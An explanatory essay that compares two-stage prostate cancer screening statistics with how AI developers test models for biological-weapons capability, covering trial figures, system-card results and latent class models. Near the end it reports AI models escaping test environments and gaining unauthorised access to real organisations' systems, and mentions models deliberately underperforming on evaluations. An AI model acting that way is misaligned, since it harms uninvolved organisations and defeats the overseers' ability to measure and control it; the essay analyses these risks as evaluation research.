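As an illustration, suppose 40 of 1,000 men have significant cancer. All 1,000 take a first test with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Those who test positive take a second test with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 60%, and only those positive on both have a biopsy.

A man with cancer reaches the biopsy only if both tests flag him, and a man without cancer becomes a false positive only if both tests are wrong about him. If the tests make their errors independently, the probabilities multiply:

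combined sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂ = 0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

combined specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) = 1 − 0.10 × 0.40 = 96%

Here Se and Sp stand for sensitivity and specificity.

| Per 1,000 men | First test only | Both tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sent for biopsy | 128 | 67 |
| Significant cancers found | 32 | 29 |
| False alarms | 96 | 38 |
| Significant cancers missed | 8 | 11 |
| Positive predictive value | 25% | 43% |

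The second test spares about 58 men a needless biopsy but misses about 3 more cancers, or one missed cancer for every 18 men spared. Whether this is a good trade depends on how harmful a biopsy is and how much a delayed diagnosis matters. If men are tested every two years, a later test could find many of the missed cancers while they are still curable.

The second test cannot find the 8 cancers that the first one missed, because the men who have them never take it. Finding them requires a lower cut-off on the first test, which a second test makes more practical. Möller and colleagues studied this in men with a PSA between 1.8 and 2.99, whom most programmes would not investigate at all. Using the 4Kscore, doctors would have sent 29% of these men for MRI and found 15 of the 27 significant cancers that MRI and biopsy found. A 44% miss rate is poor for a second-stage test, but with a PSA cut-off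 of 3.0 doctors would have missed all 27 in that screening round.

### When both tests make the same mistakes

The calculation above assumes that a false alarm on the first test doesn't make a false alarm on the second more likely. Real tests often wrongly flag the same men. If the second test wrongly flags 60% of the healthy men who take it, instead of 40%, false alarms fall from 96 to 58 rather than to 38, and the positive predictive value reaches only 33%. In the extreme case, the second test repeats every error of the first and removes no false alarms.

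In general, the combined false-positive rate is

(1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂) + *c*,

where *c* is the covariance between the two tests' results in men without cancer, a measure of how often they are wrong together. It is zero when the errors are independent and 0.02 in this example.

Correlation between the tests has the opposite effect among men who have cancer. If both tests respond to the same large tumours, the second misses fewer of the 32 cancers that the first detected. A second test related to the first is therefore less useful, but also less risky.

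The 4Kscore and PSA are far from independent tests. In men with a PSA of 3.0 or more, the 4Kscore had a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 45%. In men with a PSA between 1.8 and 2.99, the same cut-off gave a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 72%. If the 4Kscore's errors were independent of PSA's, the figures should have been similar in both groups. The difference is to be expected, because total PSA is one of the 4Kscore's ingredients. The second test's accuracy therefore has to be measured in people whom the first test flagged, because multiplying PSA's sensitivity by a 4Kscore figure from some other group of men isn't valid.

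The panel and MRI seem to overlap less. Möller and colleagues found a suspicious scan in 18% of men with the lowest 4Kscores and in 22% of those with the highest. But among men with suspicious scans, the share with significant cancer rose from 13% to 50% as the score went up. The panel evidently detects something the radiologist does not see, although the 50% is based on only 18 men.

### Three randomised trials

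ProScreen, a Finnish trial, uses three tests in sequence. Men with a PSA of 3.0 or more have a kallikrein panel, those who score 7.5% or more have an MRI, and those with a suspicious area on the scan have a biopsy of that area. *Prostate Cancer Screening With PSA, Kallikrein Panel, and MRI* (Auvinen, Tammela and colleagues, 2024) reports the first round, in which the researchers invited 15,201 men aged 50 to 63 and did not invite 45,544 others.

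About half of the invited men, 7,744, took part. UroToday's *Results from the First Screening Round of the ProScreen Screening Trial* (2024) follows them through each stage:

| Stage | Men |
|---|---|
| Had a PSA test | 7,744 |
| PSA of 3.0 or more | 752 |
| Kallikrein score of 7.5% or more | 526 |
| Suspicious MRI | 211 |
| Biopsy of the suspicious area | 209 |
| Significant cancer found | 113 |
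| Low-grade cancer found | 22 |

As a precaution, doctors also took systematic biopsies from 53 men whose scans were clear but whose PSA density was high. This was worthwhile, since it found 15 of the 128 significant cancers that the screening detected, along with 10 more low-grade ones. In total, 262 men had a biopsy, about a third of those with a raised PSA, and nearly half of the biopsies found significant cancer.

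Of all the men invited, including those who stayed away, 1.13% were diagnosed with significant cancer, compared with 0.62% of the uninvited men. For low-grade cancer, the figures were 0.26% and 0.14%. That is one extra significant cancer for every 196 men invited and one extra low-grade cancer for every 909. This comparison measures the benefit of the whole pathway over no invitation, so it cannot show what the panel or the MRI contributed.

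Göteborg-2 isolates the effect of MRI better, because all its participants had a PSA test and those with a raised level had an MRI scan. Men in the reference group then had a systematic biopsy whatever the scan showed. Those in the experimental groups had a biopsy only if the scan was suspicious, and only of the suspicious area. Wallström and colleagues report that in the first round, with 17,980 men, the MRI-based rule cut detection of low-grade cancer by 54%.

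After four years, detection of low-grade cancer was 51% lower in the first round and 75% lower in later rounds. Detection of significant cancer was 16% lower, but the confidence interval ran from 34% lower to 7% higher. The trial clearly shows that MRI reduces the detection of low-grade cancer, but it does not establish how many significant cancers MRI misses. Reassuringly, only one of the 38 most dangerous cancers (grade group 4 or 5, or advanced) was in a man with a clear scan.

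The STHLM3-MRI trial in Stockholm took men aged 50 to 74 with a PSA of 3.0 or more and assigned 603 to a systematic biopsy and 929 to an MRI. *Prostate Cancer Screening in Contemporary Era* notes that most men with a clear scan had no biopsy, except those at very high risk on the Stockholm3 test. Doctors found significant cancer in 21% of the MRI group and 18% of the biopsy group, and low-grade cancer in 4% of the MRI group and 12% of the biopsy group. The MRI group needed about half as many biopsies. Men in that group who had a biopsy had both targeted and systematic samples taken, which may be why this trial, unlike Göteborg-2, found no sign that the MRI approach detected fewer significant cancers.

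Nobody yet knows whether these pathways prevent as many deaths as the older one in ERSPC. *European Code Against Cancer, 5th edition* describes the effectiveness of MRI-based screening as unknown. The ProScreen researchers plan to compare deaths after 10 and 15 years (Nevalainen, Raitanen and colleagues, 2024, *Early detection of clinically significant prostate cancer*). Until then, the case for a second stage depends on counts of cancers found, and on the assumption that finding a significant cancer after an MRI is as beneficial as finding one by the old method.

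### The cancers nobody counts

Doctors rarely biopsy men who test negative, so researchers don't learn how many of them have cancer. This makes a test look more sensitive than it is, a problem called verification bias. In the illustrative case, if only men who test positive on both tests have a biopsy, researchers find 29 cancers. The second test flagged all of them, so its sensitivity appears to be 100% instead of 90%.

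The 4Kscore's 96% sensitivity in Göteborg-2 refers only to cancers found in men with a suspicious MRI, as Josefsson and colleagues point out. The researchers counted no cancers among the other 376 men, who had a clear scan. Wei and colleagues cite a review of 42 studies in which about 9% of men with a clear scan had significant cancer. At that rate, the study would have missed 34 cancers in addition to the 54 it counted, and the panel's true sensitivity could be anywhere from 59% to 98%, depending on how many of the 34 it flagged. The number of missed cancers is probably smaller, because the men came from the general population, but the study's data can't show how many there were.

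PROKOMB, a German study that Wei and colleagues describe, shows how uncertain the share of men with a clear scan who have significant cancer can be. Of 286 men with a clear scan, 69 had a biopsy immediately or within three years, and biopsies found significant cancer in 11. That is 16% of the men biopsied but only 4% of all 286. Doctors presumably chose the men who seemed most at risk for biopsy, so the true share is likely to lie between the two.

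One way to reduce the bias is to biopsy everyone with a raised PSA regardless of the second test, as in the American 4Kscore study and the reference group of the Göteborg-2 trial. In Göteborg-2, systematic biopsies found ten grade group 2 cancers in men with clear MRI scans. The trial stopped most of these biopsies in September 2024 and so lost its best check on what MRI misses.

Palsdottir and colleagues instead searched the Swedish cancer register for men diagnosed with prostate cancer within two years of a negative test. This method requires nothing more from the patients, but a slow-growing cancer can go undetected for much longer. ProScreen also invites a random sample of men with negative blood tests to have an MRI. Its first results included no data on cancers missed at screening, according to MDedge's *New Screening Protocol May Improve Prostate Cancer Detection*.

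Later screening rounds also help, but their results are hard to interpret. In STHLM3-MRI, 1,500 men had another PSA test two to three years after the first, and 48 turned out to have significant cancer. Some of these cancers were probably present at the first test and others had grown since, but no test can now tell which are which.

### What American urologists advise

The AUA/SUO guideline sets out an order of tests, but its panel is much firmer about the start of the sequence than about the rest.

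| Step | Wording | Strength of the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Use PSA as the first test | should | Strong, high-certainty evidence |
| Repeat a newly raised PSA before any other test | should | Expert opinion |
| Use MRI before a first biopsy | may | Conditional, high-certainty evidence |
| Use a blood or urine panel to help decide on a biopsy | may | Conditional, low-certainty evidence |
| Take a systematic biopsy despite a clear MRI if the risk is otherwise high | should | Moderate, low-certainty evidence |

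The panel gives conditional advice when the benefits and harms are roughly balanced or the balance is unclear. It has good evidence on MRI but chose not to recommend it more strongly because results depend so much on image quality and expert reading. Wallström and colleagues report that the European urologists' guideline goes further, recommending an MRI before biopsy, and that this is now standard care.

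The American panel also advises against a second blood or urine test when the result could not change the decision about a biopsy. A man with a lump in his prostate or a PSA above 10 will probably need a biopsy whatever the test shows. For a man with a barely raised PSA, a very low PSA density and no other risk factors, continued screening is enough. The second test is most useful for men between these extremes.

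### What makes a second stage work

A good second-stage test measures something different from the first. Repeating the PSA test removes only the errors that change from month to month, but an MRI can clear a man whose PSA is always high because his prostate is large but healthy.

Doctors also give the second test only to men whom PSA has flagged. In the illustrative case, a quarter of those men have significant cancer, compared with 4% of all 1,000. If all 1,000 men took only the second test, it would raise 384 false alarms and have a positive predictive value of only 9%. Wallström and colleagues report that one British study using MRI as the first test needed 37 scans to find each significant cancer, while ProScreen in Finland, which used blood tests first, referred about four men for a scan per significant cancer found. The men differed between the studies, but the blood tests probably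 explain most of the gap.

Finally, doctors can check the test against a biopsy. Biopsy needles can miss a tumour, and Wei and colleagues report that 5% to 25% of men who have another biopsy soon after a clear one turn out to have significant cancer. But biopsy results are available long before anyone could count deaths. Because all 1,012 men in the American study had a biopsy, researchers could count both the 307 biopsies that the 4Kscore would have avoided and the 13 significant cancers that it would have missed.

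## Are AI models already tested in two stages?

Like doctors, AI developers have both cheap and expensive tests, and they sometimes use the cheap ones to decide whether to run the expensive ones. But they often run both together, and they have added safeguards to models without waiting for a conclusive result.

### From comparison to simulation

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes common practice among the large AI companies that belong to the forum. It covers three types of assessment.

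A relative capability assessment compares a new model with models the developer has already tested. If the new model scores consistently lower in biology than one that was safe to release without safeguards, the developer can stop testing. If it scores about the same as a model that needed safeguards, the developer can give it the same ones. Anthropic did something similar in July 2026, when it judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no more chemical or biological risk than its earlier Claude Mythos 5 and gave the new model the same protections as Claude Opus 4.8.

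A developer can clear a new AI model by showing that it is less capable than an earlier model already judged safe. This comparison is quick and cheap, but any mistake the developer made about the earlier model carries over to the new one. Prostate screening has no equivalent, because a doctor can't clear one man on the grounds that another, healthy man has a higher PSA.

In a bottleneck assessment, experts first identify an obstacle that stops most people from causing severe harm, such as a lack of laboratory skills. Testers then check whether the model can help someone overcome it. They may use question sets or agent tasks, in which the model works through many steps with software tools. They may also use red teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help from the model and judge how useful it is. If the model can't help someone overcome the obstacle, the developer can conclude that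 the risk is low. Otherwise, the developer can add safeguards as a precaution or test further.

A threat simulation assessment tests a large part of a possible attack from start to finish. In an uplift trial, for example, novices might attempt a safe imitation of the laboratory work. This kind of assessment doesn't depend on the experts having picked the right obstacle.

The forum presents the three as a rough sequence, but says developers may run them in parallel or return to an earlier one. It also suggests running uplift trials even when no other test calls for them, to check whether the experts were right about the obstacles. ProScreen does much the same by offering an MRI to a random sample of men with negative blood tests.

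### What better evidence costs

SecureBio, an organisation that designs biology tests for AI models, ranks the evidence on whether AI makes biological attacks more likely. The table summarises this ranking from *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, with the weakest evidence first.

| Evidence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Very little | Does not persuade sceptics |
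| Tests run on a computer | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars to develop, less to run | Unclear link to real harm |
| Uplift trials in a real laboratory | Millions of dollars if large enough | Slow, and easy to design badly |
| Actual attacks and near misses | The harm itself | Too late, and hard to attribute to AI |

Computer tests are most useful for ruling a danger out. If testers try hard to bring out a model's abilities and it still does badly, it probably can't give the corresponding help in real life. A high score is harder to interpret, since a model may know the textbook answer but be unable to coach someone through an experiment. Tests also become too easy as models improve. SecureBio says a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for scoring models, typically lasts a few model generations.

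Developers have rarely run human uplift trials, which are the more expensive source of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) compares seven developers and lists a trial for only one, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another could also use a version of Claude without safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. This was a controlled comparison, but nobody had to make anything work in a laboratory. By April 2026, Anthropic was running two uplift trials on a single model, according to its report on Claude Mythos Preview.

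### Biology tests on Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, a report on what the model can do, how the company tested it and which safeguards it has. The card for Claude Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, shows how the tests fit together. (Claude Fable 5.1 is the same model with the safeguards that ordinary users get.)

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon that could cause a catastrophe. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace one of the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon.

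For each automated test, Anthropic sets a score that it would consider notable:

| Automated test | Threshold | Notable result | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | CB-1 | Above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | CB-1 | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 |
| Designing DNA that suppliers' safety checks would miss | CB-1 | All criteria met for 10 of 10 viruses | 1 of 10 |
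| Predicting and designing RNA sequences | CB-2 | Better than 75% of human participants | Exceeded |
| Predicting whether altered virus shells assemble | CB-2 | Better than a specialised protein model | Exceeded |

Mythos 5.1 therefore had a notable result on every test but one. Anthropic plans to drop that test because it doubts that a good score means the DNA would work.

The image questions no longer help much in telling which recent model is the most dangerous. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.55, Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59, all far above the experts. When Anthropic updated the way it runs the test, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 swapped places in the ranking. A doctor would have the same difficulty with PSA tests if every man's result were far above the cut-off.

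The RNA test can stay informative longer as models improve, because its data are unpublished and its human comparison group is strong. The 57 participants came from the top of the US job market for people who apply machine learning to biology, and each had two to three hours. Mythos 5.1 made eight attempts. Its predictions beat those of the 90th-percentile participant, and one attempt beat the best participant. Anthropic considers this skill necessary but not sufficient for designing dangerous biology.

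The results of the human-run tests were less alarming. Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it offers insights only a world-leading expert could. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists considered the model comparable to a knowledgeable expert, while a third gave it 0. The chemists' ratings varied widely, as did the accuracy of the radiologists in PROBASE. No expert has yet rated one of Anthropic's models at the world-leading level.

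In a separate exercise, five biologists with doctorates each worked with an expert in using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an imaginary engineered disease, a harmless task that requires some of the same skills as a harmful one. Two teams had a specialist in plant disease and three did not. The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought they could not have completed the task without the model.

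This result seems to conflict with Anthropic's conclusion that Mythos 5.1 cannot replace scarce expertise, although a plant pathologist with a doctorate is not necessarily a world-leading expert. The exercise also had no control group, so the participants were guessing how they would have done without the model.

### Two positive results, two different responses

The automated tests raised concern about both thresholds, and Anthropic responded differently to each. For CB-1, it said that the model "may cross" the threshold and treated the model as if it had, without trying to confirm this with a laboratory trial.

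For CB-2, it relied on the human-run tests to clear the model. They had exposed four weaknesses:

- The model rarely produced original ideas, and tended to return to the same design whatever the prompt.
- It went along with the user's approach instead of challenging it, and presented plans too optimistically.
- It sometimes misrepresented the findings of real papers.
- It gave unhedged estimates and drew up laboratory plans that ignored practical limits.

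Experts could catch such mistakes, but less experienced users tended to carry them forward. This is the closest AI testing comes to following a raised PSA with an MRI, because computer tests flagged the model and a slower test that measures something different gave a reason not to act on the flag.

This second stage is less dependable than MRI, however. Most participants used an earlier version of Mythos 5.1 that Anthropic had trained without safeguards, so that nobody would mistake a refusal for a lack of ability. Anthropic suspects this version was somewhat weaker in the same respects that led it to clear the model, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. In its *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, MCNAIR objects that the decision depends on human-run tests that may have involved fewer than ten experts. There is no equivalent of a biopsy to show how often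 such a panel wrongly clears a model.

The threshold has also changed. In June 2026, Anthropic said in the card *Claude Fable 5* that its decision on CB-2 was "much less clear" than for earlier models, and that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-funded attackers. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy. Decisions made before and after the change are therefore not strictly comparable, just as case counts are not when studies define significant cancer differently.

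### Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2

Three weeks after the Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5.5, partly by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its results differed only modestly, and it did not improve on several weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1 and gave it the same expanded biology safeguards as Fable 5.1.

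Claude Mythos 5.2 followed in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from another planning exercise with a 16-hour limit. Participants worked on one of two scenarios, about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) or rare-earth metals, and 27 of 32 said they could not have finished in time without the model. Graders estimated that people without it would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the submissions, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with Opus 5.5. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model still misjudged which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

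Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards, agrees, but doubts that this method would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance. He also complains that nobody knows what result would have led to a different decision. The estimate of working days supports this complaint, because it rose by almost 80% in seven weeks and is hard to interpret without an agreed cut-off. Urologists argue about whether the PSA cut-off should be 3 or 4, but they set it before they see the patient's result.

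### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

On paper, OpenAI and Google are closer to the medical model than Anthropic is, because crossing OpenAI's indicative thresholds or Google's alert thresholds triggers a closer look. Anthropic treats notable scores as one part of a wider body of evidence, and it runs both automated and human tests on its most capable models whatever the scores. It may skip expensive tests, such as uplift trials, for a model that does not advance the frontier of capability, because the results are unlikely to change the assessment. American urologists similarly advise that tests can be skipped when a man's next step is already clear.

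OpenAI is also moving towards tests of research ability. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, highlights three from November. One uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics to test whether the model can predict if experiments will support a hypothesis. Another measures whether it can invent new methods in computational biology. A third, by Sequitur Research, has it carry out simulated laboratory work with harmless organisms. These tests are more demanding than a virology quiz, but all three are still in SecureBio's second level because nobody does physical laboratory work.

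### A trial in a real laboratory

The closest thing to a confirmatory test is a trial by the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026). In the summer of 2025, Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models or with only the internet. The novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus.

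The models made no significant difference to the main outcome. About 5.2% of the AI group completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on the secondary measures. It had a higher success rate in four of five individual tasks, with the largest gap in growing cells (69% against 55%). Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.7 to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further through the steps of each task.

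SecureBio considers this the only uplift trial so far with enough participants, but it could still have missed a large effect on the main outcome because few people in either group succeeded. By a standard calculation, with about 76 people in each group, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if AI raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 22%. Detecting a doubling would have taken more than 600 participants. PLCO had a similar weakness.

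The models of mid-2025 therefore probably did not turn novices into competent virologists, but the trial does not rule out that they gave some help. It also provides little evidence about CB-2, which concerns well-funded teams rather than beginners.

The trial is even weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. Between April and November of that year, Anthropic alone tested at least seven newer models, from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2. A better model might avoid the mistakes that held the participants back, and people have had more practice using AI. SecureBio expects researchers could afford to repeat such a trial perhaps once a year, but not for every model.

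A positive result would last longer than a reassuring one. As a reader of SecureBio's essay pointed out in a comment, if one model clearly helps novices, its more capable successors presumably do too, and the remaining question is whether the safeguards work. Similarly, in screening, a man with a confirmed cancer does not need to be screened again, while a man with a normal PSA needs another test in a few years.

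### Safeguards before confirmation

AI testing differs most from prostate screening in what happens after a worrying result. When a man's PSA is high, his doctor waits for a biopsy before deciding whether to remove his prostate.

In May 2025, Anthropic took a different approach and released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, which it calls ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model would give significant help with biological weapons. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for the model reports uplift trials, expert red teaming and a range of automated biology tests, which did not establish that the model was dangerous.

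Anthropic has "conservatively" treated a series of later models as having reached CB-1. For Mythos 5.1, the protections include programs that check conversations in real time, restricted access to exemptions, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic also restricted the model's help with biology research that has both peaceful and harmful uses, even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2.

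Once safeguards are in place, a company has less reason to find out whether the model needed them. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold if the corresponding protections already exist. This saves effort, but a flagged model may never get a firm diagnosis, and researchers then lose a case that could have shown how accurate the first test was.

There are still good reasons to act early. SecureBio argues that wrongly clearing a dangerous model would do far more harm than wrongly flagging a safe one. Safeguards are also easier to reverse than surgery. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 blocked by about 85%, because too many of them were harmless. It continued to block help with more sensitive work, such as virology and toxicology.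 Vetting users can also reduce the burden of safeguards. Anthropic lets biomedical organisations apply for the less restricted Mythos version, while everyone else uses Fable (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

OpenAI's handling of Astra was closer to the medical sequence, because OpenAI suspected a danger and then confirmed it with further testing. Confirmation is easier in cybersecurity, where testers can watch a model break into real software on an isolated computer, than in biology, where they must rely on proxies.

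### How convincing does a test need to be?

Some people in AI safety think that developers need much harder tests, because critics can explain away any result from the existing ones. If a model does well on virology questions, a sceptic can reply that knowing facts is different from running an experiment. If the model can also work out why an experiment failed, the sceptic can say that a novice would not know what to ask it. If novices then succeed in a laboratory with the model's help, the sceptic can say that the virus may have been an easy one, or that the laboratory may have been better than a terrorist's would be. The sceptic can add that obtaining materials and planning an attack would still be obstacles.

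People are reassured whenever a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, but passing a test never convinces them that the model is dangerous. Developers could keep making the tests harder until a model is dangerous and still lack evidence strong enough to justify expensive measures such as stopping development.

The proposed solution is to decide what result would change minds, then design a test that could produce it. For example, researchers could give non-experts about $50,000 each, three months and a secure but basic laboratory, and ask them to produce a relatively harmless virus. Half would have an AI model to guide them, and the rest would have only the internet. Participants would have to find the method, buy the equipment and learn the skills themselves. Experts and officials would agree beforehand on what result would justify action. They could find it difficult to agree, since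 a 5% success rate might alarm some people but not others.

SecureBio agrees that laboratory trials are more convincing than computer tests, but warns that critics rarely consider the risk of waiting for them. Developers release models faster than anyone can run a large trial, and a model may do harm before the trial is finished. Even a good trial may not persuade someone who is worried about a different kind of attacker. For instance, a trial of novices provides little evidence about people with some laboratory training, who SecureBio's essay suggests are more likely to attempt an attack.

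SecureBio proposes a compromise in which a few expensive trials show which cheap tests are informative. Researchers would study the participants' conversations with the models, identify the advice that helped or misled them, and build computer tests of the same skills. If scores on those tests correlated with success in the laboratory, developers could use them to judge later models. Doctors similarly check a blood panel against biopsies before relying on it.

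This seems better than relying on either kind of test alone, but it needs more data than anyone has. Only nine people in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, and the models had no clear effect for a cheap test to predict. Researchers could learn more from the individual tasks, where more participants succeeded, but they would still need more trials, preferably including one in which a model makes an obvious difference.

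Evidence from real misuse is beginning to appear. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. These cases show that some people seek this kind of help, but they do not show whether the model gave them an ability they lacked. SecureBio warns that this would be difficult to prove even after an attack.

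### When the test does harm

Testing an AI model can do damage, just as a biopsy can cause an infection. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and gained access to the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that the company then checked its own records and found three cases in which a Claude model had reached the internet during a test and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems.

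A man can weigh the chance of infection before he agrees to a biopsy, but Hugging Face had no choice about the test that put it at risk. The danger also grows with the ability the testers are looking for. A biopsy is about as likely to cause an infection whether or not the man has cancer, whereas a model that is bad at hacking will probably stay inside its test environment. Developers therefore need the strongest containment for the tests most likely to give a positive result.

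## Can the error rates of AI evaluations be known?

Researchers could measure the accuracy of the 4Kscore because every man in the American study had a biopsy. To measure an AI test battery in the same way, evaluators would have to count how many models it flags in a group known to be dangerous and in a group known not to be, but nobody has either group.

### No biopsy for a model

A disaster caused by a model would be the most direct proof that it had crossed a capability threshold, but such disasters have rarely or never happened.

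Testers can prove that a model is able to do a task by watching it succeed. But as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues, they cannot prove that it is unable, because a better method might reveal an ability they missed. In one benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of software flaw. When other researchers connected the same model to better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability. A model that underperformed on purpose would add what *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) calls "an unmeasurable error".

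A model's success in a test does not establish whether it is dangerous either, because the tasks are only proxies and experts disagree about what they show. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too much on the assumption that making weapons takes hands-on skill, and may create a false sense of security. If this is right, some past negative results were false, but no existing test can show which.

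A numerical threshold is easier to check, but it can still be hard to tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated research includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz cites a METR estimate that AI was speeding up research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated Mythos 5.2 as having crossed the threshold, but Anthropic disagrees.

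Even if it were known for certain which models were dangerous, there would be too few of them to measure a test battery's sensitivity precisely. Measuring a sensitivity of about 90% to within 10 percentage points takes around 35 dangerous models. If there were only three and the battery flagged them all, its true sensitivity could still be as low as 37%. Closely related models also provide less information than independent ones, since a test that works on one version of Claude will probably work on the next.

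The base rate, the share of models that are dangerous, is also unknown, and it seems to be changing, which makes an old base rate a poor guide to the next model. According to the broadcaster WDBO, Anthropic believes its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biology, but is no longer certain about its current ones.

### Estimating accuracy without a reference test

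Medical researchers have faced a milder version of this problem. For diseases such as tuberculosis, no test is accurate enough to establish who has the disease. Researchers sometimes treat the best available test as perfect, but this makes other tests look worse than they are. If the best test misses a sick patient and another test detects the disease, the second test's correct result is counted as a false positive.

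With a latent class model, researchers do not have to choose a reference. They give several imperfect tests to the same people and assume that each person belongs to one of two hidden ("latent") classes, diseased or healthy. They then estimate the error rates and prevalence that best explain how often each combination of results occurs.

Two tests can give four combinations of results. The frequencies of these combinations add up to 100%, so only three of them are independent. That is too few to estimate the five unknowns, which are the two sensitivities, the two specificities and the prevalence. With a third test, there are seven independent frequencies and seven unknowns, which is just enough data to estimate them all.

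Researchers with only two tests can give them to two populations instead. The second population adds only one unknown, its prevalence, so the results provide six numbers for six unknowns. According to *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis*, a study of sheep and goats, the populations must differ in prevalence, each test must be equally accurate in both, and the tests must make their errors independently.

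Independence matters because the method infers accuracy from agreement. If two tests have independent errors, the covariance between their results (a measure of how far they agree beyond chance) is

π(1 − π)(Se₁ + Sp₁ − 1)(Se₂ + Sp₂ − 1),

where π is the prevalence and Se and Sp are the sensitivities and specificities. The more the tests agree, the more accurate they must be. But two tests that make the same mistakes also agree, and the method then mistakes their shared errors for accuracy.

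Medical tests are often wrong about the same patients, as PSA and the 4Kscore are. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023) explain in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* that severe disease is easier for every test to detect, so the tests tend to miss the same mild cases. Cerullo, Pinkney and colleagues (2025) write in *Latent class multivariate probit and latent trait models for evaluating test accuracy* that the assumption of independent errors is "rarely - if ever" thought to hold in practice.

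Statisticians can add terms for shared errors, but each term is another unknown. The results of five tests give 31 independent numbers. A model with a shared-error term for every pair of tests, in both the diseased and the healthy, has 31 unknowns, so no data are left to check whether the model is right.

*Latent Class Log‐Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* (Okkaoglu, Welton and colleagues, 2026) tested several such models on simulated patients whose true condition was known. In a scenario based on childhood tuberculosis, with 2,000 patients, the researchers specified which tests had linked errors. The model still overestimated one test's sensitivity by 11 to 13 percentage points on average in two of the three simulated versions. When they did not specify the links and allowed for them in patients both with and without the disease, only 78% of the calculations reached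 a stable answer. More patients usually helped the models that allowed for shared errors, but the model that wrongly assumed independence was about as biased with 5,000 patients as with 2,000.

### Would this work for AI models?

Latent class models are meant for situations like that of AI developers, who have several imperfect tests and no reference standard. But the simulations used 500 to 5,000 patients, and far fewer advanced AI models exist. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 12 commercial models on chemical and biological danger in *FUSE*. Five two-outcome tests have 32 possible combinations of results, and 12 models could produce at most 12 of them.

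General benchmarks cover more models, but a model that scores well on one benchmark usually scores well on the others. According to *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) puts the figure at 79% for a set of recent leading models.

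This does not prove that tests for dangerous capabilities share errors, because a common factor could be the danger itself. But general ability probably does cause shared errors, as severity of disease does in medical tests. A very capable model that lacks some skill an attacker needs will still do well on most biology tests, and those tests will all wrongly flag it as dangerous. Claude Mythos 5.1 may be an example. If Anthropic was right that the model fell short of CB-2, both of the company's automated CB-2 tests gave false positives.

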